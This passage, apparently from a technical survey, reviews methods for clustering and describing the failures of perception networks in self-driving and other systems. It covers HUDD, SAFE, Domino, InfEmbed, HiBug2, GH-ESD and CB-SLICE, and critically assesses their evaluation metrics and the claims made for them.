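Lidar has a version of the pixel-share problem, because the number of points it returns from an object falls roughly with the square of the object's distance. A pedestrian who produces 400 points at 10 metres produces about 25 at 40 metres, so the nearby road and buildings dominate any comparison of whole scans. Radar usually returns even fewer points from a person, but it directly measures speed towards or away from the sensor. Unlike a single camera image, it can therefore distinguish someone walking towards the car from someone standing still.

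Joining the sensors' data into one list again raises the problem of weights. Suppose the camera supplies 1,000 numbers and the radar 10, all on the same scale. The camera then accounts for about 99% of the average squared distance, so the groups depend almost entirely on camera data. Engineers can rescale each sensor's data to give the sensors equal influence, but that would be a poor choice if the failures came only from the camera.

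Analysts can instead cluster each sensor's data separately and then combine the groups. A combination such as "glare in the camera, normal lidar" is easier to interpret, and it distinguishes the failure of one sensor from the failure of two at once. But ten camera groups, eight lidar groups and six radar groups give 480 combinations, many of them nearly empty.

Sequences add a time dimension, so a ten-second clip at 20 images per second, with 500 numbers per image, contains 100,000 numbers. Averaging over the clip reduces them to 500 but erases the order, so a clip of a pedestrian stepping onto the road has the same average as that clip played backwards. A half-second event also fills only 5% of the clip, and the other 95% dominates the average, much as the background dominates an image. Cutting the clip around the event helps but requires finding the event first.

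*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information about sequences a self-driving car's internal features contain. It used 90,000 real scenes of 5 to 15 seconds and the features that the car's perception software had already computed from its sensor data. A small neural network learned to predict from these features which of 68 types of conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path, occurred in each scene. Its average F1 score was 0.80, where 1 means no missed and no false labels. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.58 on the same features. Removing the part of the network that relates the features in a sequence to each other lowered its score to 0.75.

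The network was trained on labels, so this is not a clustering result. The features contain much information about the conflicts that a simple weighted sum largely misses. Clustering by an ordinary distance between the same features would probably separate the conflict types less well than the trained network does, because it has no labels to learn from. The score measures agreement with labels from a largely automated program, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as equivalent to human labels. They report results for all the sensors together, so the figures do not show how much lidar or radar contributed.

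## Grouping known failures to find their causes

Clusters that mix failures with correctly handled inputs are hard to interpret, so engineers can cluster only the failures. The pedestrian detector might miss someone in 2,000 test images, too many to study one at a time.

1. Collect every test input on which the component failed.
2. Cluster these inputs.
3. Look at a few members of each cluster, often five.
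4. Name what they have in common, which is the suspected cause.
5. Judge how likely the cause is in operation, how much harm it could do and what would remedy it.

The last step requires knowledge that the clusters do not contain. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, give the example of a network that monitors a car's seats and fails when a child seat contains a bag. This may be very common, but it causes a false alarm, not a hazard. Engineers could retrain the network with more such images or, if that doesn't work, add a radar sensor. Misjudging where the driver is looking is more serious, because the car may not notice that the driver has stopped watching the road.

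The feature that the failures in a cluster share may not be their cause. If every image in a cluster shows parked cars, the cars may be hiding pedestrians, or they may just be common in city streets. To tell the difference, engineers need to compare the cluster with images the system handled correctly.

### HUDD: grouping by the network's response

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a method that assumes failures with the same cause involve the same neurons. HUDD works backwards from the network's output to calculate each neuron's *relevance*, which is how much the neuron contributed to that output. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and two lower neurons contributed 3 and 1 to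 it, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The relevance values of all the neurons in one layer form a *heatmap*.

1. HUDD computes a heatmap for every failed image and every layer.
2. It rescales each layer's values to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each layer, it calculates the straight-line distance between every two heatmaps.
4. It applies agglomerative clustering with Ward's linkage to each layer and finds the number of clusters from the knee of a curve.
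5. It keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest score.

The score of a layer is

score = (1/k) × Σ (nᵢ/n) × dᵢ

where k is the number of clusters, nᵢ is the number of images in cluster i, n is the number of failed images and dᵢ is the average distance between two images in cluster i. A low score is supposed to indicate tight clusters, but it also depends on the size of the layer. In AlexNet, the older design behind most of the tested networks, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 values and another's has 4,096. If the values differ by the same typical amount in both, distances in the larger layer are about 3.25 times as long, so HUDD tends to prefer the smaller one. Dividing by k also favours layers with many clusters. Neither preference has anything to do with why the network failed.

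Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, which identified gaze direction, drowsiness, head position, the location of facial features, traffic signs and whether a person wears glasses. HUDD returned 14 to 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the facial features network. Inspecting five images per cluster would cover between 1.5% and 23% of the failed images.

For three networks that used simulated images, the researchers also checked the clusters against the simulator's settings. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if, within it, one listed setting varied at most half as much as among all the failures and had an average close to a listed value. By this test, 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 15 of 17 head-position clusters and 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters had a plausible cause. The test is fairly lenient,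 since half of all possible gaze angles count as close to a border. But some clusters that did not pass had an obvious theme missing from the list, such as visible white teeth.

The clusters also required different fixes. More training images could help with gazes near a border. Another cluster showed eyes looking straight ahead, and the network had no class for this, so its developers would have to add one. A third showed unlikely face positions, which suggested a problem with the simulator.

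### SAFE: grouping by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internal values, but companies often buy networks that they cannot modify. HUDD is also sensitive to noise, because thousands of tiny differences between irrelevant neurons can add up to a large distance. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed SAFE, which uses only the images.

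SAFE runs each failed image through VGG-16, a general image network, to get 512 features. It reduces these to 256 with principal component analysis, then clusters the images with DBSCAN. It sets DBSCAN's radius at the knee in a plot of nearest-neighbour distances. It chooses the minimum number of inputs by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest silhouette score.

These automatic settings determine whether engineers see a rare cause. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. DBSCAN would have labelled these images as noise if the minimum had been above ten. For the head-position network, the automatic minimum was nine, so a group of ten would barely have been large enough.

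The two methods also use different kinds of similarity to group images. If drops on the lens make the pedestrian detector fail by day and by night, SAFE may put the day and night images in separate clusters because they look different. HUDD could group them together if the drops disturb the same neurons. But a missed pedestrian has no box in the output to trace relevance from, so engineers would first have to choose another starting point.

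### Choosing images for retraining

Both methods can also select new training images. Engineers collect a large pool of unlabelled images, the method picks those that resemble known failures, and the engineers label only these. HUDD gives each cluster a quota:

quota = 0.3 × (size of test set) × (1 − accuracy) × (cluster's share of the failures)

The gaze network had 132,630 test images and an accuracy of 95.95%, so the quotas add up to about 1,611 images. A cluster with 10% of the failures gets about 161 of them. HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar failed image, or to the next closest if that cluster is full. Once the images are labelled, HUDD duplicates them at random until every cluster has the same number, so that rare causes appear as often in training as common ones.

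SAFE selects the same total number of images as HUDD, but it compares new images with the core points of the DBSCAN clusters and sets each cluster's quota by how many pool images are closest to it. Suppose 30% of the detector's failures come from drops on the lens, but the engineers recorded the pool in a dry month. HUDD reserves 30% of the images to be labelled for that cluster and fills the quota with irrelevant images. SAFE should select few or no images for it. Neither method rejects images beyond a fixed distance, so both can select images that the component already handles well.

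Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler methods that label the same number of randomly chosen new images. One trains the network on all of these images, and the other trains it only on those it got wrong. The table shows the better result of the two for each network, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy before | After, random images | After, HUDD's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
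| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial features | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

The largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, for facial features, but random images achieved 28.84 points. Most of the improvement came from having more data, including faces of new people, and HUDD's clusters added between 0.30 and 2.08 points. Even that advantage may be overstated, because HUDD chose new images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set.

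Overall accuracy does not show whether retraining removed any particular cause of failure. After retraining, the gaze network still made about 93% as many errors as before. A safety engineer would want the failure rate for each cause before and after retraining, measured on new images. For SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues report improvements of up to 35% over the original networks and better overall results than HUDD.

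### A comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE are pipelines that each combine a kind of feature, an optional way of reducing the features and a clustering algorithm. In the 2023 study, Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 such pipelines, using eleven kinds of features. Eight came from four general image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each used unmodified or after further training (*fine-tuning*). The other three were an autoencoder's embedding, relevance heatmaps of the input layer and heatmaps of the layer HUDD selects. The researchers combined each kind of feature with no reduction, principal component analysis or UMAP, and then with k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN.

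The tests covered six networks. Four used synthetic images to determine gaze direction, drowsiness, head position and who or what was on the back seat. The other two used real dashboard images to predict the steering angle and the positions of other cars.

The true cause of a failure is usually unknown, so the researchers created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them in one of nine ways:

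- a hand in front of the face
- a white mask over the nose and mouth
- sunglasses
- eyeglasses with the eyes still visible
- random noise
- blur with a radius of 30 pixels
- darkness, with brightness reduced to 0.3 of the original
- scaling, which shrinks the picture and puts it on a black background
- an unfamiliar everyday object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat.

The researchers used noise, blur, darkness and scaling as causes of failure for all six networks. They used the four kinds of face covering only for the head-position network, and the everyday object only for the back-seat network. This gave 29 network-cause pairs, each with 20 to 90 images. For each network, the researchers also added as many unaltered failures as they had images for one cause. These unaltered failures made up about 17% of the 2,390 images.

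They scored the pipelines with two measures.

- The *purity* of a cluster is the share of its images that have its most common injected cause. A pipeline's purity is the average over its clusters.
- *Coverage* is the share of causes that the pipeline finds. A cause counts as found if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

A cluster of 20 images with 17 blurred and 3 dark ones has a purity of 85% and does not count as finding either cause. With 18 blurred images, it would count as finding blur. (Coverage here refers to causes among the failures, and has nothing to do with whether the test data cover the operational input space.)

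Attaoui and colleagues recommend a pipeline that combines unmodified VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN. It averaged 94.3% purity and found 96.7% of the causes. In an earlier user study, the group found that five images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause. At 94.3% purity, five random images from a cluster would all show the same cause about three times in four, and most would still show it if one or two were exceptions.

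The table compares this pipeline with four others that also use unmodified networks and UMAP. "Less common" and "not injected" refer to two further tests.

| Features and algorithm | Purity | Causes found (of 29) | Clusters | Less common causes found | Causes found, not injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 85% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 71% | 95% |
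| Inception-V3, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 82% | 94% |
| VGG-16, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 46% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, k-means | 91.9% | 15 | 18 | 34% | 47% |

High purity alone does not show that a method has found all the causes. The k-means pipelines have purities above 90% but miss about a third to a half of the injected causes. DBSCAN finds nearly all of them but produces about six clusters for each cause, and for the head-position network it produces 77 clusters for eight causes. As in the Bendplatz study, small groups make high purity easier to reach.

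Small groups also create more work. Attaoui and colleagues calculate that the recommended pipeline saves 91% of the effort of looking at every image, but they count inspecting a whole cluster as the same work as looking at one image. They justify this with animations that show a cluster's images in quick succession. If an engineer instead looks at five images in each of the 174 clusters, that is up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving can fall to about 56%.

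The heatmap features gave less pure clusters than features from the unmodified image networks. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps cannot capture causes that affect every pixel. For example, two blurred faces can have different heatmaps if the network relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other.

### Rare causes

To test less common causes, Attaoui and colleagues made ten new sets of failures for each network and varied the number of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures in its set, which was the median share. By this definition, about half of the causes are infrequent, including some that account for one failure in six.

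The recommended pipeline found all of the more common causes and 85% of the infrequent ones. Its coverage was above 90% for causes that produced between 5% and 20% of the failures. No pipeline did well on causes that produced less than 5%.

Clustering can miss a rare but dangerous cause of the pedestrian detector's failures. If 40 of its 2,000 missed pedestrians (2%) were people lying on the road, DBSCAN might label those images as noise or add them to a cluster of empty dark streets. Yet a car that doesn't brake for someone lying on the road is probably more dangerous than one that briefly misses a person on the pavement. Engineers can reduce the risk of overlooking such failures by inspecting the noise and by clustering the severe failures separately, where these 40 images would make up a larger share.

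### Failures that nobody injected

For gaze, drowsiness and head position, the researchers also tested the pipelines on failures already in the test data. They used the simulator's settings to assign likely causes, such as a head turned to the border between two classes. The recommended pipeline found every cause, with a cluster purity of 87%, so it must have found even a head position that accounted for only 6 of 865 images. DBSCAN and UMAP with HUDD's heatmaps had a higher purity of 92% but found only 91% of the causes.

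This is the most useful evidence for the method, because nobody had painted the causes onto the images. However, the coverage rule was more lenient than before. A cause counted as found if it was the most common one in a cluster, even if it accounted for far less than 90% of the images.

The test also excluded failures without a known cause, so it covered only 283 of the 506 failed images for drowsiness and 865 of the 1,580 for head position. An engineer most needs help with the excluded failures, since the simulator's settings already explain the others.

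Purity is also a weak measure for drowsiness, because 279 of the 283 images shared one cause, an unrealistic position of the pupil. (An image could have more than one cause.) A single cluster of all 283 images would have had a purity of 99%.

### Does the method find all unsafe scenarios?

Attaoui and colleagues claim in their abstract that the best pipeline enables engineers "to detect all the unsafe scenarios". Their results support a narrower claim, partly because the injected causes were unusually easy to separate. Strong blur, a black border or a drawn mask changes many pixels similarly in every image, and a general image network can easily recognise such changes. A pedestrian's dark coat in front of a dark hedge changes very little of the image. The altered images also had one known cause each, whereas a real failure may result from rain, a low sun and a partly hidden child together.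 A clustering algorithm puts the image of such a failure in at most one group, so its other causes may go unnoticed.

The scores also exclude every cluster that contained no injected image, because the researchers did not know the causes in those clusters. This can make a pipeline look better than it is. If a pipeline returned ten pure clusters of altered images and five clusters of ordinary failures, each an even mixture of two causes, its reported purity would be 100%, but its average purity over all fifteen clusters would be 83%. In practice, engineers have only ordinary failures. Images that DBSCAN labels as noise do not lower purity either, and a cause can count as found even if most of its images are labeled as noise.

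The best pipelines all used unmodified image networks. The researchers fine-tuned some of the networks on the test sets from which the failures came, which would normally cast doubt on the results, but the pipelines with fine-tuned networks mostly did worse. With density-based clustering, their median purity was about 40%, compared with 80% for all pipelines with unmodified networks. Fine-tuning probably removed features that would have helped the networks recognise the injected causes, because the fine-tuning data contained no such causes.

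The best pipeline's score may also be partly due to chance, because the pipeline was chosen from 99 and scored on the same data. Chance probably isn't the main explanation, since each of the four unmodified networks, when combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, found at least 90% of the causes on average. But the recommended pipeline found only four of the five causes for the back-seat network, with a purity of 79.7%. A safety argument should therefore say that the method found most causes that were visually distinct and produced at least 5% of the recorded failures, not that it found 96.7% of all unsafe scenarios.

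The clusters also need names before they can be used in a safety argument. SEDE, another method from the same group, automatically derives expressions that describe what the failed images have in common. Attaoui and colleagues suggest combining it with the best pipeline.

### Counting faults instead of failures

Researchers also use clusters of failures to compare testing methods. Suppose two test sets each reveal 50 failures of the pedestrian detector. All 50 in the first set come from drops on the lens, while those in the second come from drops, glare, dark clothing and people partly hidden by cars. Developers learn much more from the second set, although the number of failures is the same.

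In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) count *faults*, which they define as distinct root causes of failures. They use a procedure by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which extracts VGG-16 features from the training and test images on which the model failed, reduces the features' dimensionality and clusters them with HDBSCAN. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose the settings by using two measures of cluster quality and inspecting the clusters. They observed that failures shared a cause within a cluster but not across clusters.

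CAFD is a method for deciding which unlabelled images to label and test first. It uses the tested network's outputs and uncertainty, the distances between images, and a new measure called the *concept failure ratio*. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, supplies the ten concepts that best match each image. For each concept, CAFD estimates from the training data how likely the tested network is to fail when that concept is present. CAFD then combines these features using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to rank the images.

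CAFD found more faults than five other methods on three networks and data sets, including ImageNet. When testers could label only 1%, 3% or 5% of the images, its average fault detection rate was 10% to 19% better than the next best method's. CAFD took about 840 seconds to rank the ImageNet test images.

All the methods faced the same clusters, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. The number of faults is much less certain. In the 99-pipeline study, the recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for 28 causes, so counting each cluster as a fault would have overstated the total sixfold. The count also depends on the method. For the network that detects glasses, HUDD found 14 clusters of failures and SAFE found two. For drowsiness, HUDD found 14 and SAFE typically found 26. (SAFE's figures come from repeated training of the networks, so the failures were not exactly the same.)

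If one cause produces six clusters that look different, a testing method can be credited with finding six faults for selecting varied images of the same problem. A cause whose failures all end up as noise is not counted as a fault. A better check would be to retrain the network on images from one cluster and see whether only that cluster's failures disappear. If several clusters improve together, they probably share a cause. HUDD's retraining experiment cannot show which clusters share a cause, because it used images for all the clusters at once.

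### Causes that produced no failure

Clustering can reveal a cause only if that cause has already produced failures in the data. Suppose the detector always misses people in wheelchairs at dusk, and such people appear in one image in 100,000. A random test set of 50,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none. If DBSCAN needs nine of these failures to form a cluster, even 900,000 independent images have only a 54% chance of containing enough.

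Choosing retraining images by their similarity to known failures can reinforce this blind spot. Attaoui and colleagues point out that SAFE excludes images that fail for causes not seen in the test set. They justify this by assuming that the test set represents real use, but a failure with a new cause is evidence that it doesn't. Engineers can compensate by reserving part of the labelling budget for random images and for images far from every known cluster.

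They can also create failures by altering images, as the 99-pipeline study did. This may show how well the detector works with blur or a covered face before either occurs on the road, but it tests only causes that someone has thought of.

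## Finding groups where the component fails more often

Clusters that contain only failures cannot show whether one scenario is more dangerous than another. Suppose 800 of the detector's 2,000 missed pedestrians were standing beside parked cars. If the test images show 40,000 pedestrians beside parked cars and 60,000 elsewhere, the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in both places. To notice this, engineers must group successes and failures together and compare the groups' failure rates, which HUDD and SAFE do not do.

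### A formal definition

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define what such a search should find. A model performs worse on a group if

E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

where S is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others, ℓ scores an output (say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), E is the average, and ε is the smallest difference that matters for the application. The group must also be *coherent*, meaning that its members share something an expert would recognise.

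In the first section's invented figures, the detector was right in 80% of images from rainy nights and 99.8% of the others. Rainy nights are a failure group if ε is ten percentage points, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for their trained models. The detector failed on 2.9% of all night images, which is 29 times the daytime rate but only 2.8 points above it, so night as a whole is not a failure group at that ε. For a component that rarely fails, engineers need a much smaller ε or a threshold on the ratio of the two failure rates.

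A search method returns functions that decide whether an input belongs to each group. Under the formal definition, the method succeeds if, for every true failure group, it returns a group in which more than a chosen share of the members belong to that failure group. The returned group may be tiny, so a method can succeed by returning ten images of rainy nights even if thousands more are in other groups. The functions may also use the correct answer for each input, which is not available to a car on the road, so engineers cannot necessarily use them to assign inputs to groups in operation.

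### Domino's mixture model

Domino computes an embedding of every input with a network trained on pairs of inputs and texts, such as CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each input came from one of several groups, each with its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. For group j, the model estimates

- its share of the data, P(Sⱼ)
- a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings z
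- the probability of each correct label y
- the probability of each prediction ŷ by the tested component.

The fitting procedure alternates between calculating how probably each input belongs to each group and re-estimating the groups. It looks for the values that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. When γ is zero, the method is ordinary clustering. When γ is very high, the method mostly groups inputs by type of outcome, such as misses and false alarms.

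Raising γ can move a failure from a group where the detector does well to one where it does poorly. For example, consider two equally large groups of images that all contain a pedestrian, whom the detector finds in 90% of group A and 20% of group B. The detector then misses a pedestrian in a new image whose embedding is 20 times as probable in A as in B. Each group's weight is this relative probability multiplied by the group's miss rate raised to the power γ. With γ = 1, the weights are 20 × 0.1 = 2 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so the image belongs to A with a probability of 71%. With γ = 2, they are 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 and 1 × 0.8² = 0.64, so it belongs to B with a probability of 76%.

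Domino groups inputs partly by whether the component failed on them, which helps to concentrate failures where an engineer can see them. For the same reason, the failure rate in a Domino group is not an estimate of the failure rate for a kind of scene.

Finally, Domino describes each group with a phrase. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference.

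### Tests on groups with known failures

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 cases in which they knew a failure group in advance. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They produced the groups in three ways:

- making a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class
- linking the class to something irrelevant, so that the model could learn the wrong cue
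- giving a subclass wrong labels with a probability of 1% to 30%.

In practice, some models that detect collapsed lungs relied on an irrelevant cue, the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and often missed patients who had not yet received one.

Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the researchers had produced the group. These results make Domino useful for debugging, but it missed 64% of the planted groups, so a search that finds nothing provides little evidence of safety. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn of a false sense of security.

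With trained models and photographs, embeddings from general networks beat the tested model's own internal values by nearly 15 percentage points on *precision-at-10*, the share of a returned group's ten most typical members that belong to the true group. Unmodified image networks also did best in the 99-pipeline study.

When the classifier had learned an irrelevant cue, sorting the photographs by label and prediction worked better than the mixture model. This is probably because a bird detector that relies on sky raises false alarms at empty skies, so the false alarms already form the failure group. Engineers should try this sorting first, since it takes almost no effort.

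### Grouping by the training examples behind an error

Similar-looking failures can have different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define coherence by cause: two errors belong together if the same training examples influenced them. They estimate how much the error on a test input z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

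I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. ∇L lists how much the loss changes with a small change in each of the network's weights, and H describes how those rates vary as the weights change. A test input would need one influence value for every training example, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses this information into an *influence embedding*, usually of 100 numbers. Multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding the products gives the approximate influence. InfEmbed then groups the test inputs by applying k-means to their embeddings.

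If the method uses only the network's last layer and ignores H, the similarity of two inputs is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

where y is the correct answer, p the predicted probabilities and x the values that enter the last layer. Take a network that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". If it gives a visible pedestrian a probability of 0.1, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). Another miss, at 0.2, gives (0.8, −0.8), and a pedestrian it finds with a probability of 0.95 gives (0.05, −0.05). The first factor is 1.44 for the two misses but only 0.09 for a miss and a success. Outcomes therefore influence the groups here too, without a γ to set.

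On the cases built for Domino, InfEmbed had higher average precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and group type. For rare subclasses in photographs, it scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. In a separate test with artificial pictures, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%, but a larger share of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, 15% compared with 7%.

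A group can contain images that seem unrelated. In one group of ImageNet photographs, a network often misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training examples that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake, so the errors plausibly had a common cause. A person sorting the images by eye would be unlikely to group them together, and clustering by appearance would probably have separated them.

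Wang and colleagues also tried InfEmbed on a language model that sorted news reports into four subjects. One group contained 45 business reports that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. In another group of 139 reports, accuracy was 3%, but many of the reference labels seemed to be wrong. Engineers should check the labels before they repair a model, because a group of mislabelled reports looks like a group of model failures.

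### Naming the conditions before grouping

A different approach is to describe every image in words before looking for failures. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as visibility, clutter and sharpness. The model then assigns each image one tag per attribute. HiBug2 searches combinations of tags for groups on which the component scores at least 0.2 below its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

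The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty attributes with four tags each allow 72,960 combinations of three tags. HiBug2 narrows the search by using the fact that adding a tag never makes a group larger. If fewer than ten images show "night, rain", it does not need to examine "night, rain, umbrella".

Each group is described by its tags, and whether an image belongs to it does not depend on the detector's output. The failure rate of "night, rain, umbrella" is therefore the rate for all test images with those tags, which makes it easier to interpret than the rate of a Domino group. Chen and colleagues argue that a few tagging errors rarely change a group's average, but in a group of ten, one wrongly tagged image can change the failure rate by ten percentage points.

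For cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of driving images, HiBug2 returned 4,808 failure groups for the detector YOLOv8 and more than 2,000 for each of three others. These are too many to investigate individually, and they overlap heavily. On average, any two detectors shared 86% of their worst tenth of groups, which suggests that these failures came from hard scenes rather than weaknesses peculiar to each network.

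Adding training images from the worst groups raised one KITTI detector's mean average precision from 0.651 to 0.683, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 0.655. Unlike HUDD's retraining test, this test used separate images for finding the groups, choosing the new data and measuring the result.

HiBug2 can also suggest conditions that the test set lacks. It takes a known failure group and replaces one tag with the most similar alternative, for example "dusk" with "night". Object-detection performance on groups predicted this way was 64.6% below the overall level. These predictions can help engineers decide what to record next, but they are limited to conditions similar to known failures.

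#### Whole sentences about single objects

Tags express relations poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show what hides the bicycle. Tags on a whole image also can't separate a success from a failure when the image contains several bicycles. VISLIX addresses the second problem by clustering cropped objects. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both by testing sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" on individual objects.

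1. A language model proposes conditions that should be difficult, and a network that processes images and text describes regions of the actual data to suggest more.
2. For each object, the second network answers whether a sentence applies. The method converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score from 0 to 1.
3. Among objects that score above 0.5, the method checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. If they do, it keeps the sentence.

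Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on 21 expert-defined kinds of detection failure in about 12,000 images. Its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD returned 102 sentences, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged 74% of the sentences and 36% of the combinations relevant to a known failure group.

The test was easier than real debugging because the researchers had replaced every prediction outside the known failure groups with the correct answer. Real data also contain scattered errors, which can make these groups harder to find. The third step fits a line to the errors in each of many small windows of objects and keeps the steepest slope, which will often be steep just by chance. A version that used rank correlation and corrected for the number of sentences tested gave similar results and would be easier to defend to a reviewer.

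#### Concepts inside the model

HiBug2 and GH-ESD describe images with networks unconnected to the tested component, so their explanations may be plausible but wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts human-defined concepts, such as "umbrella" or "dark clothing", and then calculates its answer only from those predictions. Engineers can change one concept by hand and see how much the answer changes.

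CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the greatest effect on the failed inputs and groups those inputs by the model's confidence in each concept. It learns groups whose members tend to share both true and predicted concepts. An engineer can then tell whether the detector overlooked an umbrella, and so needs to recognise umbrellas better, or recognised every concept but had rarely seen them together, and so needs more examples of the combination.

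On four data sets with known failure groups, CB-SLICE reached a precision-at-10 of 0.78 to 1.00. On the same models, Domino scored 0.41 to 0.86, HiBug2 0.20 to 0.60 and k-means at most 0.21. The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE because it receives only the failures, whereas a method that groups all inputs must also separate failures from successes. Konforti and colleagues also used the silhouette to choose the number of groups for k-means and Domino, which can dilute a failure, as the eight-scene example showed.

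Because CB-SLICE leaves out successes, it cannot by itself give a failure rate. It also needs a model with a concept layer and good concept labels, so it is of little use to a company that bought its detector as a finished product.

One of its examples shows that the obvious description of a failure group may be too broad. A model had to distinguish land birds from water birds, and most training pictures showed each against its usual background. Land birds on water were the known failure group, yet the model classified about 80% of them correctly. In one group of failures, the model had also misjudged the bird's size, and nearly all medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

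### How often people name the right problem

Engineers usually act on the description of a group rather than on the group itself. For example, if they decide that the detector fails with umbrellas, they will collect pictures of umbrellas. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are right.

The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 failure groups. As a baseline, the researchers added 20 random samples of the network's failures. Fifteen computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning each viewed the top 20 images from 12 groups and wrote down, for each group, where they thought the network performed worse. Three students reviewed each group.

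The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description, whether or not the network had failed on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
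|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot groups | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino groups | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The photographs used to check the hypotheses came from the same collection the algorithms had searched, so some failures that suggested a hypothesis may also have helped confirm it. Success rates on new data could therefore be lower.

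Students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a group. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Students also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different ones for 30%.

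A clear group can mislead people because of how the algorithm selects its images. Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures of pedestrians with umbrellas, and the detector misses 50 of them, or 5%, the same rate as for other pedestrians. An algorithm that looks for similar failures might group 16 of the misses with 4 of the successes. An engineer who sees 20 umbrellas and an 80% failure rate would reasonably conclude that umbrellas are the problem. But the algorithm picked nearly a third of the umbrella failures and less than half a percent of the umbrella successes, so the cluster's failure rate doesn't apply to pedestrians with umbrellas in general.

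Even when umbrellas in general do not explain a group of missed detections, the group may still have a real cause, such as umbrellas that cover the person's head. More pictures of ordinary umbrellas would not fix that. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counterexamples. Here, a few dozen umbrella pictures with successful detections would quickly cast doubt on the idea that umbrellas in general are the cause.

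### The worst of many groups

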